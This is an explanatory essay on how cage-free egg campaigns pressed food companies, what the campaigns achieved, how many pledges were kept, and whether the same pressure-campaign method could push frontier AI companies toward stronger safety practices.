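# Cage-free egg campaigns as a model for pressing AI companies on safety

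## How the cage-free campaigns worked and the proposal to copy them

In cage-free egg campaigns, animal-welfare groups press food companies to make cage-free pledges, which are public promises to buy or sell only eggs from uncaged hens, usually by a stated year. When a company declines, some groups start a pressure campaign, a sustained series of protests, adverts, petitions and bad press aimed at that company until it accepts the demand. By September 2025 advocates had collected more than 2,750 cage-free pledges worldwide, according to *Better for Animals*, an evidence review by Animal Charity Evaluators. Since 2023 a few people have proposed using the same method to make frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, more careful about safety. Others doubt that it will work on AI companies.

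### Cages, and who buys the eggs

A battery cage, the world's most common housing for laying hens, is a wire cage set in rows and tiers of identical cages. American hens usually had 48 square inches each, about half a sheet of office paper, until McDonald's, Burger King and other chains began in 2000 to require 67 to 72, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Lewis Bollard, February 23, 2017* (2017). Caged hens cannot dustbathe, nest, perch or spread their wings, according to an Open Philanthropy account of the campaigns. Cages do help farmers by reducing pecking and cannibalism and making eggs cheaper. Cage-free hens live loose in barns or in multi-level sheds called aviaries, often without going outdoors. An "enriched" cage gives hens roughly twice the space of a battery cage, along with a perch and a nest box. The European Union has allowed enriched cages since it banned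 battery cages in 2012, but a cage-free pledge rules out both.

Grocers, restaurant chains, hotels, food manufacturers and food-service companies, which run canteens for universities, hospitals and offices, all buy eggs in bulk. *How the Humane Society convinced nearly 100 food companies* (Shanker, 2015) reported that Aramark, one of the largest food-service companies, expected to buy 230 million eggs in 2015, compared with about 258 for the average American. One policy at Aramark therefore covered as many eggs as about 890,000 people eat in a year. The four largest American food retailers held 13% of the market in 1990 and hold about 33% now. *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (Open Philanthropy, 2025) lists this increased concentration among the reasons the campaigns worked.

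Shoppers were a poor target because people are more willing to vote for cage-free eggs than to buy them. In November 2018, 61% of California voters backed a ban on selling eggs from caged hens, when cage-free eggs made up only 14% of egg consumption there. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) explains the difference by treating hen welfare as a public good. Let λ be the money value that a person puts on avoiding one carton of caged eggs, whoever eats it. In a shop, paying the extra price for cage-free eggs, p₂ − p₁, changes only one carton, so the person buys them only if λ is at least p₂ − p₁. Under a ban, the person pays the same extra price but everyone's carton changes, so the person votes for it if λ is at least (p₂ − p₁)/(1 + N₁), where N₁ is the number of other people who buy caged eggs. If cage-free eggs cost a dollar more and there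 are 999 other buyers, the threshold is a dollar for buying cage-free and a tenth of a cent for voting for the ban. Another explanation, for which the paper cites some experimental support, is that many shoppers think they are already buying cage-free eggs. A company policy avoids both problems, because people don't have to choose when a canteen stocks only cage-free eggs.

Egg farmers are poor targets because the public does not know their names, so campaigners have no brand to attack and few places to protest, as Animal Charity Evaluators point out. Campaigners could also have gone to legislatures, but farm lobbies are strong there. The Humane League's *The Case Study Proving This Movement Works* gives the weak legal protection of farmed animals as a reason for going to companies directly.

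### From a polite email to a public pledge

A campaign begins in private. Josh Balk, who worked on food companies for the Humane Society of the United States, often started with a polite email asking the chief executive for a meeting. There he presented figures, photographs and video without blaming the company. He also made an ask, the campaigners' word for the specific change they demand of a company. Companies had previously faced several different demands at once, but from about 2015 most of the big American farm-animal groups agreed to press the same ask, going cage-free. *Why Are US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* (Bollard 2017) lists that agreement among the reasons for the campaigns' success.

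If talks stall, the company has to choose between committing and facing a campaign. The Humane League, the American group best known for pressure campaigns, sends the company a list of the tactics it plans to use, including street protests, its director of campaigns told Animal Charity Evaluators in June 2017. Many companies gave in after seeing the plan. In September 2016, Aaron Ross of The Humane League gave such a warning to executives at the French retailer Carrefour. He told them that activists in chicken costumes would appear at headquarters and shops, and that adverts and social media would tie the brand to cruelty. The meeting failed because they could not agree on a date for switching to cage-free eggs. Within a few months, Carrefour agreed to go fully cage-free in France, and the country's other leading retailers followed.

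If a company still refuses, campaigners increase the pressure in stages. Supporters sign petitions, fill the company's Facebook page with comments and phone its offices. Campaigners release video from egg farms and buy adverts around the headquarters, then in newspapers and occasionally on television. In the hardest cases, celebrities including Brad Pitt and Ryan Gosling have written to companies at the campaigners' request. Campaigners also buy shares so they can file resolutions for a vote at the annual meeting. Balk told Animal Charity Evaluators in June 2014 that about $3,000 of stock was usually enough for this, and that his organisation held shares in nearly every large listed food company.

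The street protests were smaller than their reputation suggests. At The Humane League's, 15 to 20 people held matching signs in silence. Organisers tried to extend each protest into a week of leaflets, phone calls and petition deliveries so that local managers would complain to their superiors. A former volunteer estimates in *THL’s David and Goliath Story* that the group had only 100 to 200 active volunteers nationwide, most of them giving 10 to 20 hours a year. According to the volunteer, executives respond to the threat to their company's reputation, and the crowd need only be large enough to make public outrage look real. It is hard to tell how much the protests themselves achieved. Subway published a policy two days after a protest at its headquarters, but The Humane League's director of campaigns admitted that a group using so many tactics together rarely knows which one worked.

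Once a company pledges, campaigners take the pledge to its competitors. Balk called the first win in any sector the hardest, and advocates moved from food service to fast food, then to manufacturers, then to grocers. The clearest case of one pledge leading to another comes from a later campaign over chickens raised for meat. Its demands grew into the Better Chicken Commitment, a pledge with five requirements that include slower-growing breeds and outside audits. Aramark held out for five weeks before pledging. Its largest competitor, Compass Group, made the same promise within 30 minutes of Aramark's, as The Humane League's president recalled in Animal Charity Evaluators' *Conversation with David Coman-Hidy of The Humane League*.

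The last step is tracking, which can go on for a decade. Campaigners record each pledge and its deadline in public databases, chiefly ChickenWatch, and press companies to report their progress. They use these records to calculate a fulfilment rate, the share of pledges past their deadline that trackers count as kept.

### Good cops and bad cops

Advocates divide the work between "good cops", who rely on dialogue, advice and public praise, and "bad cops", who tell a company to change or face a campaign. Compassion in World Farming is mostly a good cop and The Humane League mostly a bad cop, though each also uses the other's methods. Most of the pledges came from negotiation. Balk counted only four larger public campaigns by his organisation in the ten years to 2014, and The Humane League says it won the overwhelming majority of its pledges without a public campaign. Friendliness alone may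 not have been enough to win these pledges, because executives who had watched a competitor go through a campaign knew that refusing might bring one against their own company.

Schiønning, a co-founder of the animal-welfare organisation Anima International, has worked as both good cop and bad cop and sees weaknesses in each role. Good cops can deal with many companies at once and learn a lot from them, but they have little leverage, and a company that doesn't want to change can use them as "free bodyguards" against harsher critics. Bad-cop campaigns fail more often than advocates like to admit, he writes, mainly because a few people on a small budget cannot sustain them, and some companies have learned to wait them out. He prefers one negotiator who can do both. When a large retailer quietly narrowed its cage-free pledge, his side sent 42 messages over nine months, moving from polite enquiries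 to an open warning about publicity, before the retailer restored the original terms. This is a single case, and the account is his own, but it gives an idea of how much work a pledge can need after it is announced.

### The organisations and the years 2005 to 2018

The Humane League ran many of the American pressure campaigns and in 2016 founded the Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition that runs and tracks cage-free campaigns. A multinational that refuses one member can expect protests from the others in every country where it trades. By mid-2025 the alliance had 96 member groups covering 68 countries. Much of the money for the campaigns came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, where Lewis Bollard works on farm animal welfare. Open Philanthropy gave $3 million to four American groups, which used it to expand their campaigns from the start of 2016.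 In mid-2016 it recommended another $3.8 million for seven groups working abroad.

The dates below come mostly from Bollard's two accounts.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004–09 | Student groups press universities to buy cage-free eggs |
| 2005 | The Humane Society of the United States hires Balk and Paul Shapiro for its farm-animal work |
| 2008 | About 63% of California voters back Proposition 2, meant as a ban on battery cages; regulators later read it as allowing larger ones |
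| 2011–14 | The Humane Society and the egg industry jointly seek a federal law requiring enriched cages; pork and beef lobbies help to defeat it |
| Early 2015 | Aramark, Sodexo and Compass Group, the three largest food-service companies in the United States, pledge to go cage-free |
| September 2015 | McDonald's pledges for North America, and other fast-food chains follow |
| 2016 | Walmart, Kroger and the other leading American grocers pledge; the Open Wing Alliance begins |
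| 2017–18 | Campaigns spread through Europe, Latin America and Asia |

The big pledges of 2015 followed ten years of campus campaigns, undercover filming, ballot measures and small promises (Burger King and others first agreed to buy a few per cent of their eggs cage-free), which had built some supply and a good deal of nervousness. Bollard is sure that the pledges would not have happened without advocates, though he does not set out the evidence. He is more cautious about his own employer's part, saying that much or all of the success may have been inevitable after the early pledges, which came before its grants.

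### The proposal for AI

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have mostly worked on them in research posts at AI companies, in government and at think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this an "inside game" and describes protest groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI as newer arrivals. In August 2023 Jamie Harris, who had studied the history of several social movements, argued that AI safety had credible experts, such as the research centre GovAI, and protesters, but lacked a professional organisation between the two that kept steady pressure on named companies.

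The group Harris thought was missing would have permanent paid staff, so that pressure did not fade after one protest. It would target companies, whereas most advocacy addresses governments or the public, and it would be willing to be somewhat confrontational when friendly meetings failed. Harris relied mainly on the egg campaigns but also cited other movements, including the activists who cut off supplies of lethal-injection drugs and the campaigns that probably hurried Starbucks into Fair Trade coffee. These cases differ in kind, since disrupting a supply is not the same as getting a company to adopt a standard and keep to it. Harris recommended testing messages and asks, starting small campaigns early to learn from them, making serious use of volunteers, and having AI safety funders pay for experienced animal campaigners to be seconded to AI safety work.

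Tyler Johnston had by then left The Humane League's corporate campaigns to explore this idea. In June 2024 he launched The Midas Project, a non-profit that would use public advocacy to push AI companies towards stronger self-governance (Johnston, 2024, *Announcing The Midas Project*). He thought regulation would be a better remedy but was coming too slowly. The public already worried about AI but had no easy way to put pressure on companies. He believed the egg campaigns had solved a similar problem by linking an existing dislike of cages to particular brands. The Midas Project would usually ask AI companies for a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Its first target was Cognition, a start-up that makes an autonomous coding agent.

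In an appeal for funds late in 2024, Johnston said he was still The Midas Project's only full-time employee and that the group had run since the summer on less than $25,000. Open Philanthropy's first American cage-free grants came to more than a hundred times that. He called the first campaign's record weak and warned that hostile campaigns might turn AI companies' own staff against safety, a danger that egg campaigners seldom had to think about. He also suspected that companies ignore such a group until it reaches a critical size. The group has since shifted towards investigation. Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)* covers the OpenAI Files (the group's investigation of OpenAI) and OpenAI's subpoenas against non-profit critics. The Midas Project now calls itself a watchdog and takes no money from companies in the industry it monitors.

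Johnston himself had raised two of the main doubts in a 2023 reply to Harris. He suspected that food companies gave in because doing so was cheap. Cage-free eggs add a known amount to the price of one ingredient. An AI company gains by moving faster than its rivals (a racing incentive), so a safety measure that delays it might hurt it more than any campaign could.

He also had doubts about the demands. An inspector can see whether a barn has cages, but a promise to have AI models audited means little until someone decides who will audit which models, and with what tests. Companies tend to like vague promises because nobody can show that they have been broken.

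Other doubters think only governments can stop a race, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. They favor regulation and international treaties, and value campaigns aimed at companies mainly for building support for these measures.

The two sides disagree about three things. The first is the campaigns' counterfactual impact, meaning the change that would not have happened without them, relative to the money spent. For eggs, the usual measure is hen-years affected per dollar, where a hen-year is one year of one hen's life. The second is whether companies keep their pledges and whether outsiders can tell. The third is whether public pressure can ever hurt an AI company more than falling behind would.

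## How much the campaigns changed, and at what cost

Far fewer hens live in cages than when the large pledges began in 2015. *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) reports that the cage-free share of hens rose over a decade from about 13% to 45% in the United States, from about 44% to 62% in Europe, and from about 50% to 82% in Britain. Farmers in those three markets now cage 150 million fewer hens at any one time, even though demand for eggs has grown. The American share has since risen to about 48%. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) estimated that the country had 148.8 million cage-free hens at the start of July 2026, and its *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) puts the whole table-egg flock at 312 million on the same date.

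| Date | Cage-free hens (millions) | Caged hens (millions) | Cage-free share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2012 | 28.3 | 265.5 | 9.6% |
| End of 2014 | 33.2 | 281.6 | 10.5% |
| End of 2015 | 37.3 | 256.1 | 12.7% |
| End of 2018 | 59.9 | 276.1 | 17.8% |
| End of 2020 | 91.7 | 235.5 | 28.0% |
| End of 2023 | 123.9 | 197.7 | 38.6% |
| September 2025 | 136.6 | 164.8 | 45.3% |
| July 2026 | 148.8 | about 163 | about 48% |

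Most of the growth came after 2018, as companies neared their deadlines and several state bans on caged eggs took effect. Bird flu killed tens of millions of hens in the same years and sent egg prices up and down. The table alone therefore cannot show how much of the growth the campaigns caused.

### The effect of a pledge

Mendez and Peacock (2023), in *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards*, tried to separate these causes. Working at the research group Rethink Priorities, they followed 44 countries from 2006 to 2018. For each country and year they recorded the share of hens living cage-free, the number of pledges so far, whether a law against cages was in force, and how many birds had died of bird flu. In outline, their equation is:

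cage-free share = β × pledges so far + laws + bird flu + year effect + country effect

The study aimed to estimate β, the change in the cage-free share that comes with one more pledge. Comparing countries directly would be misleading, because public concern for hens may lead to both more pledges and more cage-free barns. The correlated random effects model therefore includes each country's averages over the period, including its average number of pledges. These averages account for lasting differences between countries, so β depends on changes within each country as its pledges accumulated. The year effect removes changes that occurred everywhere at once.

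Each additional pledge raised a country's cage-free share by an estimated 0.035 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.06. Because egg flocks are large, even a small change in share affects many hens. Food companies made 16 new pledges covering Canada in 2017. At the average effect, those pledges would raise the country's cage-free share by 0.56 percentage points, or about 147,000 of its 26.2 million hens.

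Companies might also pledge because their suppliers are already building cage-free barns, rather than the other way around. To test for this, Mendez and Peacock used pressure campaigns as an instrument, meaning something that affects hen housing only through its effect on pledges. Campaigns plausibly qualify because advocates aim them at food brands and almost never at egg farmers. They predicted the number of pledges from the number of campaigns, then checked whether the unpredicted part of the pledges was separately associated with housing. They found no sign that it was, so they left the instrument out of their main estimate. However, the test was not very sensitive. With the instrument included, the estimated effect of pledges was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

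The main estimate has other weaknesses. In simpler linear models, the effect fell to 0.014 points and was no longer statistically significant, although the authors give good reasons for thinking those models fit the data worse. They had no price data for most countries and had to count a pledge from a small hotel the same as one from Walmart. Their data also stop in 2018, before most pledge deadlines.

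The average also can't be applied everywhere. American companies had made more than 413 pledges by the end of 2018. At 0.035 percentage points each, 413 pledges would have raised the American cage-free share by over 14 points, but it had risen by only about 8 since 2012. The study is reasonable evidence that pledges get hens out of cages, and weaker evidence of how many. It also measures the effect of pledges rather than campaigns, and some companies would have pledged without a campaign.

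Charity Entrepreneurship, a group that helps start new charities, looked only at the United States. Its researchers estimated what the cage-free share would have been in 2017 and 2018 if only earlier trends, prices and shoppers' willingness to pay had affected it. Their estimate was about 6% of eggs. The actual share was about 16%, so campaigns might explain roughly 10 percentage points. The researchers treated this as an upper limit because they had not accounted for state laws or other kinds of advocacy. Their lower limit was 2.1 points.

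The lower limit is shaky. The researchers took a Founders Pledge estimate that The Humane League's campaigns brought each pledge forward by 1 to 1.5 years, and applied it to all 111 American pledges of 2017 and 2018, regardless of who had won them. They then multiplied the share of eggs that these pledges covered by the number of years gained and treated the result as a share of eggs, although a share multiplied by years is a different quantity. The upper limit has a clearer meaning, but the researchers calculated it by subtracting a few known causes and attributing the rest to the campaigns, so it includes the effects of any causes they missed.

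### Bird flu, prices and state laws

The same researchers got a very different answer for 2015. Between December 2014 and June 2015, bird flu and the culls to contain it killed about 12% of the country's laying hens. The price of ordinary eggs rose about 61%, which narrowed the gap with cage-free eggs. After the researchers accounted for this, only 0.6 percentage points of the cage-free share remained unexplained.

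That result is weaker evidence against the campaigns than it looks. The researchers assumed that every shopper who gave up caged eggs because of the price bought cage-free eggs instead, but some people bought fewer eggs. The big pledges of 2015 also had deadlines years away, so they could hardly have moved many hens out of cages by December. Part of that year's rise in the cage-free share came from a shrinking caged flock. If the caged flock had stayed at its 2014 size, the share would have reached 11.7% at the end of 2015, rather than the 12.7% USDA recorded.

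Later outbreaks make bird flu a less convincing explanation for the long rise. From January to September 2025, farmers lost 14.6% of their non-organic cage-free hens and 11.8% of their caged hens to the disease, yet the cage-free flock grew over the period while the caged flock shrank. Farmers were evidently choosing cage-free barns as they rebuilt, and they kept doing so when eggs became cheap again. Retail prices fell by 62% in the year to April 2026 (The Poultry Site, *US egg prices fall sharply as flock rebuilds after HPAI losses*, 2026), while the cage-free flock grew by 16% in the year to March (Agri-Pulse, *Egg prices avoid past spikes with fewer HPAI cases*, 2026).

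State laws are a stronger rival explanation for the shift to cage-free eggs. Ten states have passed cage-free laws, according to Poultry Times (2026): Arizona, California, Colorado, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nevada, Oregon, Rhode Island, Utah and Washington. USDA economists expected bans on selling eggs from caged hens to cover nearly 25% of Americans by 2026, according to Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production*. In 2025, however, Arizona delayed its ban by seven years.

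By a rough calculation, these bans could explain about 22 points of the roughly 35-point rise in the national cage-free share since 2015, leaving about 13 for pledges, prices and everything else. This assumes that the bans cover a quarter of Americans, who eat a quarter of the eggs, and that they moved those eggs from 13% cage-free to 100%. The 22 points are close to the most that the laws could have added directly, because some shops in those states had pledged and might have switched anyway. Still, the estimate suggests that laws may have moved more American hens out of cages than pledges have. Bollard and Buckland, who are enthusiastic about the campaigns, concede that among the companies furthest behind, Walmart, Kroger, Target and four others seem to have reached at least 25% cage-free, but perhaps mainly because seven states stopped them from selling caged eggs.

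Mendez and Peacock's study does little to settle how much laws against cages raise the cage-free share. In their preferred model, a law raised the share by 0.04 percentage points, compared with 5.2 in the linear models. Most of the laws in their data were the European Union's, which took effect everywhere in the same year, so there was little variation in timing from which to estimate the effect.

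Laws and pledges also reinforced each other. The groups that pressed companies also worked for the ballot measures, and a company that has already promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens has less reason to fight a ban. Balk, the Humane Society's negotiator, has said that legislators and companies each want to know what the other is doing. Campaigners can fairly claim some credit for the laws, but their strategy also included millions of dollars of election spending, so the laws do not show what pressure on companies alone would have achieved.

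### What a dollar bought

The best-known figure for cost-effectiveness dates from 2019. Saulius Šimčikas, also working for Rethink Priorities, estimated that each dollar spent on chicken campaigns between 2005 and 2018 would affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life. His formula was:

chicken-years per dollar = animals affected × follow-through × years of effect ÷ cost

He gave each input a range that he was 90% confident contained the true value. These were the inputs for laying hens:

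| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hens affected at any one time | 240–390 million | Hens covered by pledges, minus those that would have been cage-free anyway |
| Follow-through | 48–84% | Early progress reports and a survey of egg producers |
| Years of effect | 4–36 (mean 15) | Judgement about how long the change would last, and when laws or other causes would have brought it about anyway |
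| Cost | $36–84 million | Charities' spending, including undercover filming |

If we take the middle of each range, 315 million hens times 66% follow-through is 208 million hens. Multiplying by his mean of 15 years gives 3.1 billion hen-years, and dividing that by $60 million gives about 52 hen-years per dollar, close to his own average of 54. The least favourable end of every range gives 5.5 hen-years per dollar.

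The number of years of effect matters most. Raising it from 4 to 36 multiplies the answer by nine, whereas no other input changes the answer by more than about two and a half times. It is also the hardest input to check, because it depends on what would have happened without the campaigns. In later work, Šimčikas drew two lines on a graph, one for the cage-free share of a company that pledged and one for the same company's share if nobody had campaigned. The gap between the lines, added up over time, is the years of effect. Analysts disagree widely about this number. Šimčikas calculated that Animal Charity Evaluators' estimate for a Turkish group amounted to 14.3 years, whereas he would have used perhaps 40.

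Some evidence suggests the campaigns have a lasting effect. Cage systems last about 30 years, so a farmer who builds a cage-free barn is unlikely to switch back soon. When Bollard visited the world's largest poultry trade show in 2024, almost all the equipment makers he asked had stopped selling new cages in North America and Europe. In 2021, American producers stopped reporting plans for new caged farms, according to The Humane League's *Cage-Free Eggsposé* (2026).

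The range of 9 to 120 combines campaigns for hens and for chickens raised for meat. For hens alone, the figure is 12 to 160 hen-years per dollar. Animal Charity Evaluators still quoted it in September 2025, but warned that some such estimates were probably out of date. For meat chickens, the range is 0.2 to 90. It is so wide because hardly anyone could predict whether companies would keep those promises; Šimčikas estimated follow-through at 1% to 94%.

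Šimčikas also left out the cost of making companies keep their pledges after 2018. Compassion in World Farming estimates that winning a pledge takes only half the total effort, which would halve his estimate. In a much more pessimistic calculation, he used the worst value for every input and assumed that the meat-chicken campaigns achieved nothing. He then added the cost of ballot measures and lobbying, and another $200 million for enforcement that did not improve compliance. The result was still 1.25 hen-years per dollar. Someone who cares about hens at all might find that a good return, so the case for the campaigns does not depend on the high estimates.

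He estimated that American companies' pledges covered 210 to 270 million hens, and that the companies would follow through on 33 to 85% of that number. The country now has 149 million cage-free hens. Even if all of them laid eggs for companies with pledges, that would be 55 to 71% of the promised number. This is consistent with his range so far, but companies have clearly not reached its upper end on time.

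Other estimates differ mainly in what they count.

| Estimate | What it covers | Hen-years per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2016 | Early American pledges, all assumed to be kept | 250, or 38 after adding a ballot measure, investigations and its own first grants |
| Founders Pledge, 2018 | The Humane League, 2015–18 | About 10 |
| Šimčikas, 2019 | All groups, 2005–18 | 12–160 (mean 54) |
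| Šimčikas, unpublished | All groups, 2019–20 | 60 |
| Šimčikas, on 2024 budgets | Anima International in Poland | 225 for past work, 62 for future work |

The two Open Philanthropy figures describe the same pledges but differ more than sixfold because the lower one includes the earlier ballot measure and filming. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, assumed that companies would keep only 60% of their pledges.

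Šimčikas has since said that his 2019 figure was probably too low, but his later estimates also show falling returns. In the unpublished estimate, chicken campaigns from 2016 to 2018 achieved about two and a half times as much per dollar as those from 2019 and 2020. Future cage-free work in Poland consists of holding companies to existing pledges, and he expects it to achieve roughly a quarter of what past work did. The Polish figures call for some caution because Anima International paid for the evaluation and its staff supplied many of the inputs. Its early campaigners also worked for little or no money, which makes the past work look cheap.

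These figures are all averages over money already spent. A donor deciding what to fund next needs the return on the next dollar, which is usually lower because campaigners tend to target the easiest companies first. Open Philanthropy has judged that the next dollar for farm animals in general does about a fifth as well as the average in Šimčikas's 2019 analysis. For hens, that would be about 11 hen-years per dollar. The Humane League's own figure for 2022, $2.63 for each hen moved out of a cage, gives a similar order of magnitude: just under 6 hen-years per dollar if each place in a cage-free barn lasts 15 years.

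A hen-year is also worth much more when the hen leaves a bare battery cage than when she leaves an enriched one. How much more depends on how one weighs brief, intense pain against long, mild discomfort. Under the weights Šimčikas drew from a small survey, moving a hen from an enriched cage to a cage-free barn does about 6% as much good as moving her from a battery cage, while under weights from the charity incubator Ambitious Impact, it does 58% as much. This affects the value of most of the hen-years won in the European Union, which had already banned battery cages.

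### Applying the figures to AI companies

These numbers can't be converted into an estimate for AI. Analysts can work out roughly how many hens a company's egg purchases require, and everyone agrees on what it means for a hen to leave a cage. AI safety has no comparable unit to count. If a campaign persuades a company to publish a safety framework, nobody can say how much that reduces the chance of a disaster, or be sure that it does. Counting frameworks per dollar would be like counting pledges without knowing how many hens each one covers.

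The formula is still useful as a list of what a proposal for AI campaigns would have to estimate: how much a policy reduces the danger, whether the company will follow it, how long it will last, and what it costs to win and enforce. Duration looks especially difficult. Cage-free barns help keep egg pledges in place because farmers have already paid for the barns. A company can rewrite a safety framework quickly, so its effect could be short-lived unless it leads to lasting investments or laws.

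The egg averages are also a poor forecast for a first campaign in a new industry. They include the rush of 2015 to 2018, when advocates had trained staff, a simple demand and a list of companies that had already agreed. Animal Charity Evaluators warn against projecting past returns even onto other animals and other countries, and AI is a much bigger change than either. The decade before the rush is a closer comparison. Šimčikas estimated that groups spent $17 million to $38 million on chicken campaigns and related investigations between 2005 and 2015. At the end of 2012, 90% of American hens were still in cages. Low returns from the first AI campaigns would therefore be weak evidence that the method fails, and funders should expect to wait years before they can tell.

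## Whether the promises are kept and can be checked

A pledge gets hens out of cages only if the company changes what it buys, so every estimate of hen-years per dollar depends on how many companies follow through. For years, trackers reported a fulfilment rate of about 90%, and people who cite the egg campaigns as a model for AI have mostly relied on figures from that time. The rate fell sharply after the 2025 deadlines passed.

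### How trackers decide that a pledge is kept

The Open Wing Alliance's yearly *Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Report* (2022) uses figures from ChickenWatch, the public database of pledges. It sorts pledges past their deadline into "Fulfilled", "Reporting" (the company has published partial progress) and "Not Reporting" (the company has published nothing about its progress).

A pledge counts as fulfilled once the company publicly announces that all its eggs come from cage-free farms. *Tactics In Practice*, a review by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, lists three ways campaigners confirm this: reading the company's website and reports, asking a supplier, or relying on an outside audit. They do not need all three, so a pledge can count as fulfilled on the company's word alone. Lying would be risky because the supplier knows which barns the eggs came from, but the published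 fulfillment rate does not separate audited claims from unaudited ones.

Companies also have some say in what they count. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from animal groups in Asia, compares the public reports of ten multinationals. The hotel group IHG reports the share of its hotels that are "aligned" with its pledge, and it counts hotels that serve no eggs as aligned. Aramark's pledge leaves out eggs used as ingredients. Other companies use credits, paying for extra cage-free eggs in one place while they keep using caged eggs in another. The Open Wing Alliance credits the airport retailer Lagardère Travel Retail with 100% cage-free sourcing worldwide, although 38% of its Asian figure consists of credits. Lagardère disclosed the credits, and they may help as many hens as a real switch would, but a company credited with 100% cage-free sourcing may still be using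 caged eggs.

A bigger weakness is that the rate counts companies, not hens, so a café chain counts as much as Walmart. A reader commenting on Betts (2025), the post announcing that year's results, pointed out that the rate overstates progress if the companies with the most hens keep fewer of their pledges. There is good reason to think they do. Bollard and Buckland estimated in June 2025 that seven large laggards, including Walmart, Kroger and Target, had spared over 30 million hens by going at least 25% cage-free. If 25% of their eggs represents 30 million hens, the missing 75% represents about 90 million. By comparison, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reports that the 85 global companies that reported progress in 2024 improved the lives of an estimated 3.3 million hens in total. The seven laggards barely affect the rate because it covers more than a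 thousand companies.

Progress in the United States looks worse when measured by the share of hens that are cage-free. Faunalytics cites an estimate that meeting companies' pledges would have required 75% of American hens to be cage-free by 2025. The actual share was about 46%.

### Before and after the 2025 deadlines

| Date of count | Deadlines included | Pledges kept |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 2020 or earlier | 85% |
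| April 2022 | 2021 or earlier | 88% |
| Spring 2023 | 2022 or earlier | 89% |
| April 2024 | 2023 or earlier | 89% |
| July 2025 | 2024 or earlier | 92% |
| February 2026 | 2025 or earlier | 64% |

The first five rows come from the alliance's yearly reports and the last from Faunalytics, which used ChickenWatch data. The last row includes all the older pledges, most of which companies had kept, so it doesn't show how badly the newest group did.

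The trackers have not published a separate rate for pledges due in 2025, but their counts suggest that companies kept roughly three in ten. About 1,150 pledges were due by the end of 2024 (Ethical Marketing News' *New Report* (2025) gives 1,147 companies), and Faunalytics puts the number due in 2025 at more than 1,000, for a total of about 2,150. If companies kept 64% of these, they kept 1,376. Faunalytics gives a rate of 93% for the 2024 deadlines, and if that rate holds for all the earlier pledges, 1,070 of the kept pledges were due before 2025. That leaves about 306 kept pledges out of the 1,000 due in 2025.

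The estimate depends on counts that do not quite match. A year earlier, the Open Wing Alliance (2024) had listed 1,342 pledges due by 2023, more than the 1,147 it later gave for a longer period. Using the higher number lowers the estimate to about 25%. If as many pledges fell due in 2025 as in all the years before, it rises to about 35%. The February count was also early, since some companies had surely met a December deadline but not yet reported it, and trackers do not count a pledge as kept until the company reports it. Late reports will raise the figure, though perhaps not by much, since the rate for the 2024 deadlines rose by only one percentage point between July 2025 and February 2026.

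Hardly anyone tracking the pledges expected this. In 2022 the Open Wing Alliance expected companies to meet every pledge due by 2025 on time. As late as August 2025, Sarfas wrote that the record for earlier deadlines was a good sign. But those deadlines applied to different companies. A company that promises to finish by 2020 probably has less to change than one that asks for ten years, and many of the early finishers were in Europe, where battery cages were already illegal. Faunalytics adds that campaigners often got companies to accept 2025 as a common benchmark, whether or not it was realistic. The American restaurant and convenience-store chains that finished took 6.57 years on average.

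| Region | Due by 2024, kept by July 2025 | Due by 2025, kept by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 96% | 70% |
| Latin America | 90% | 50% |
| Africa | 88% | 62% |
| Asia | 86% | 58% |

North America had the lowest rate even before the 2025 deadlines, at 77%. Canada did especially badly. In 2016 every major Canadian grocer promised, through the Retail Council of Canada, to sell only cage-free eggs by the end of 2025. Mercy For Animals (2025) reviewed 16 chains and found that, with two months left, none had kept the promise or published a clear plan.

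### How companies back out

Walmart was the first big American grocer to back away from its cage-free pledge. Bollard and Buckland report that it called the pledge an "aspiration" that its customers and suppliers had not kept pace with. Kroger followed, saying its customers' purchases of cage-free eggs had grown only slowly. Target waited until it could point to bird flu and high egg prices.

By mid-2025 Albertsons and Marriott were still publishing their progress but had quietly dropped the promise to reach 100% cage-free. More companies did something similar in 2026. The Humane League's review of American food manufacturers found that most had kept their pledges, including Hershey, Danone and Campbell's, but that HP Hood, Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had removed their policies altogether (Ohlemeier, 2026, *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand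 Trust*). The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS*, a campaign page tied to the alliance's yearly report on corporate transparency, names six global brands that are abandoning their pledges, including Unilever, Aldi Süd and Wyndham Hotels. Some of the six deleted their deadlines from their websites, and others stopped disclosing progress.

A third way to evade the promise is to keep it only where that is easy. Unilever reports 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7%, and it has said it will end its global commitment. In its September 2026 policy, Kraft Heinz promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. IHG reports that 99.2% of its American hotels are aligned with its pledge, compared with none in Greater China. The advocates behind these comparisons concede that cage-free eggs are scarcer in Asia, but Hilton reports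 more than 95% cage-free eggs at its managed hotels in Malaysia and Thailand.

Campaigners can sometimes get companies to reinstate a dropped pledge or report their progress. The German retailer REWE reinstated its pledge eleven days after the Open Wing Alliance named it in the 2025 transparency report, and said it was 83% of the way to meeting it, according to The Humane League's *WHAT THE OPEN WING ALLIANCE MADE POSSIBLE IN 2025*. Best Western had published no progress for years, but after repeated protests outside its hotels it reported that about 70% of its eggs were cage-free.

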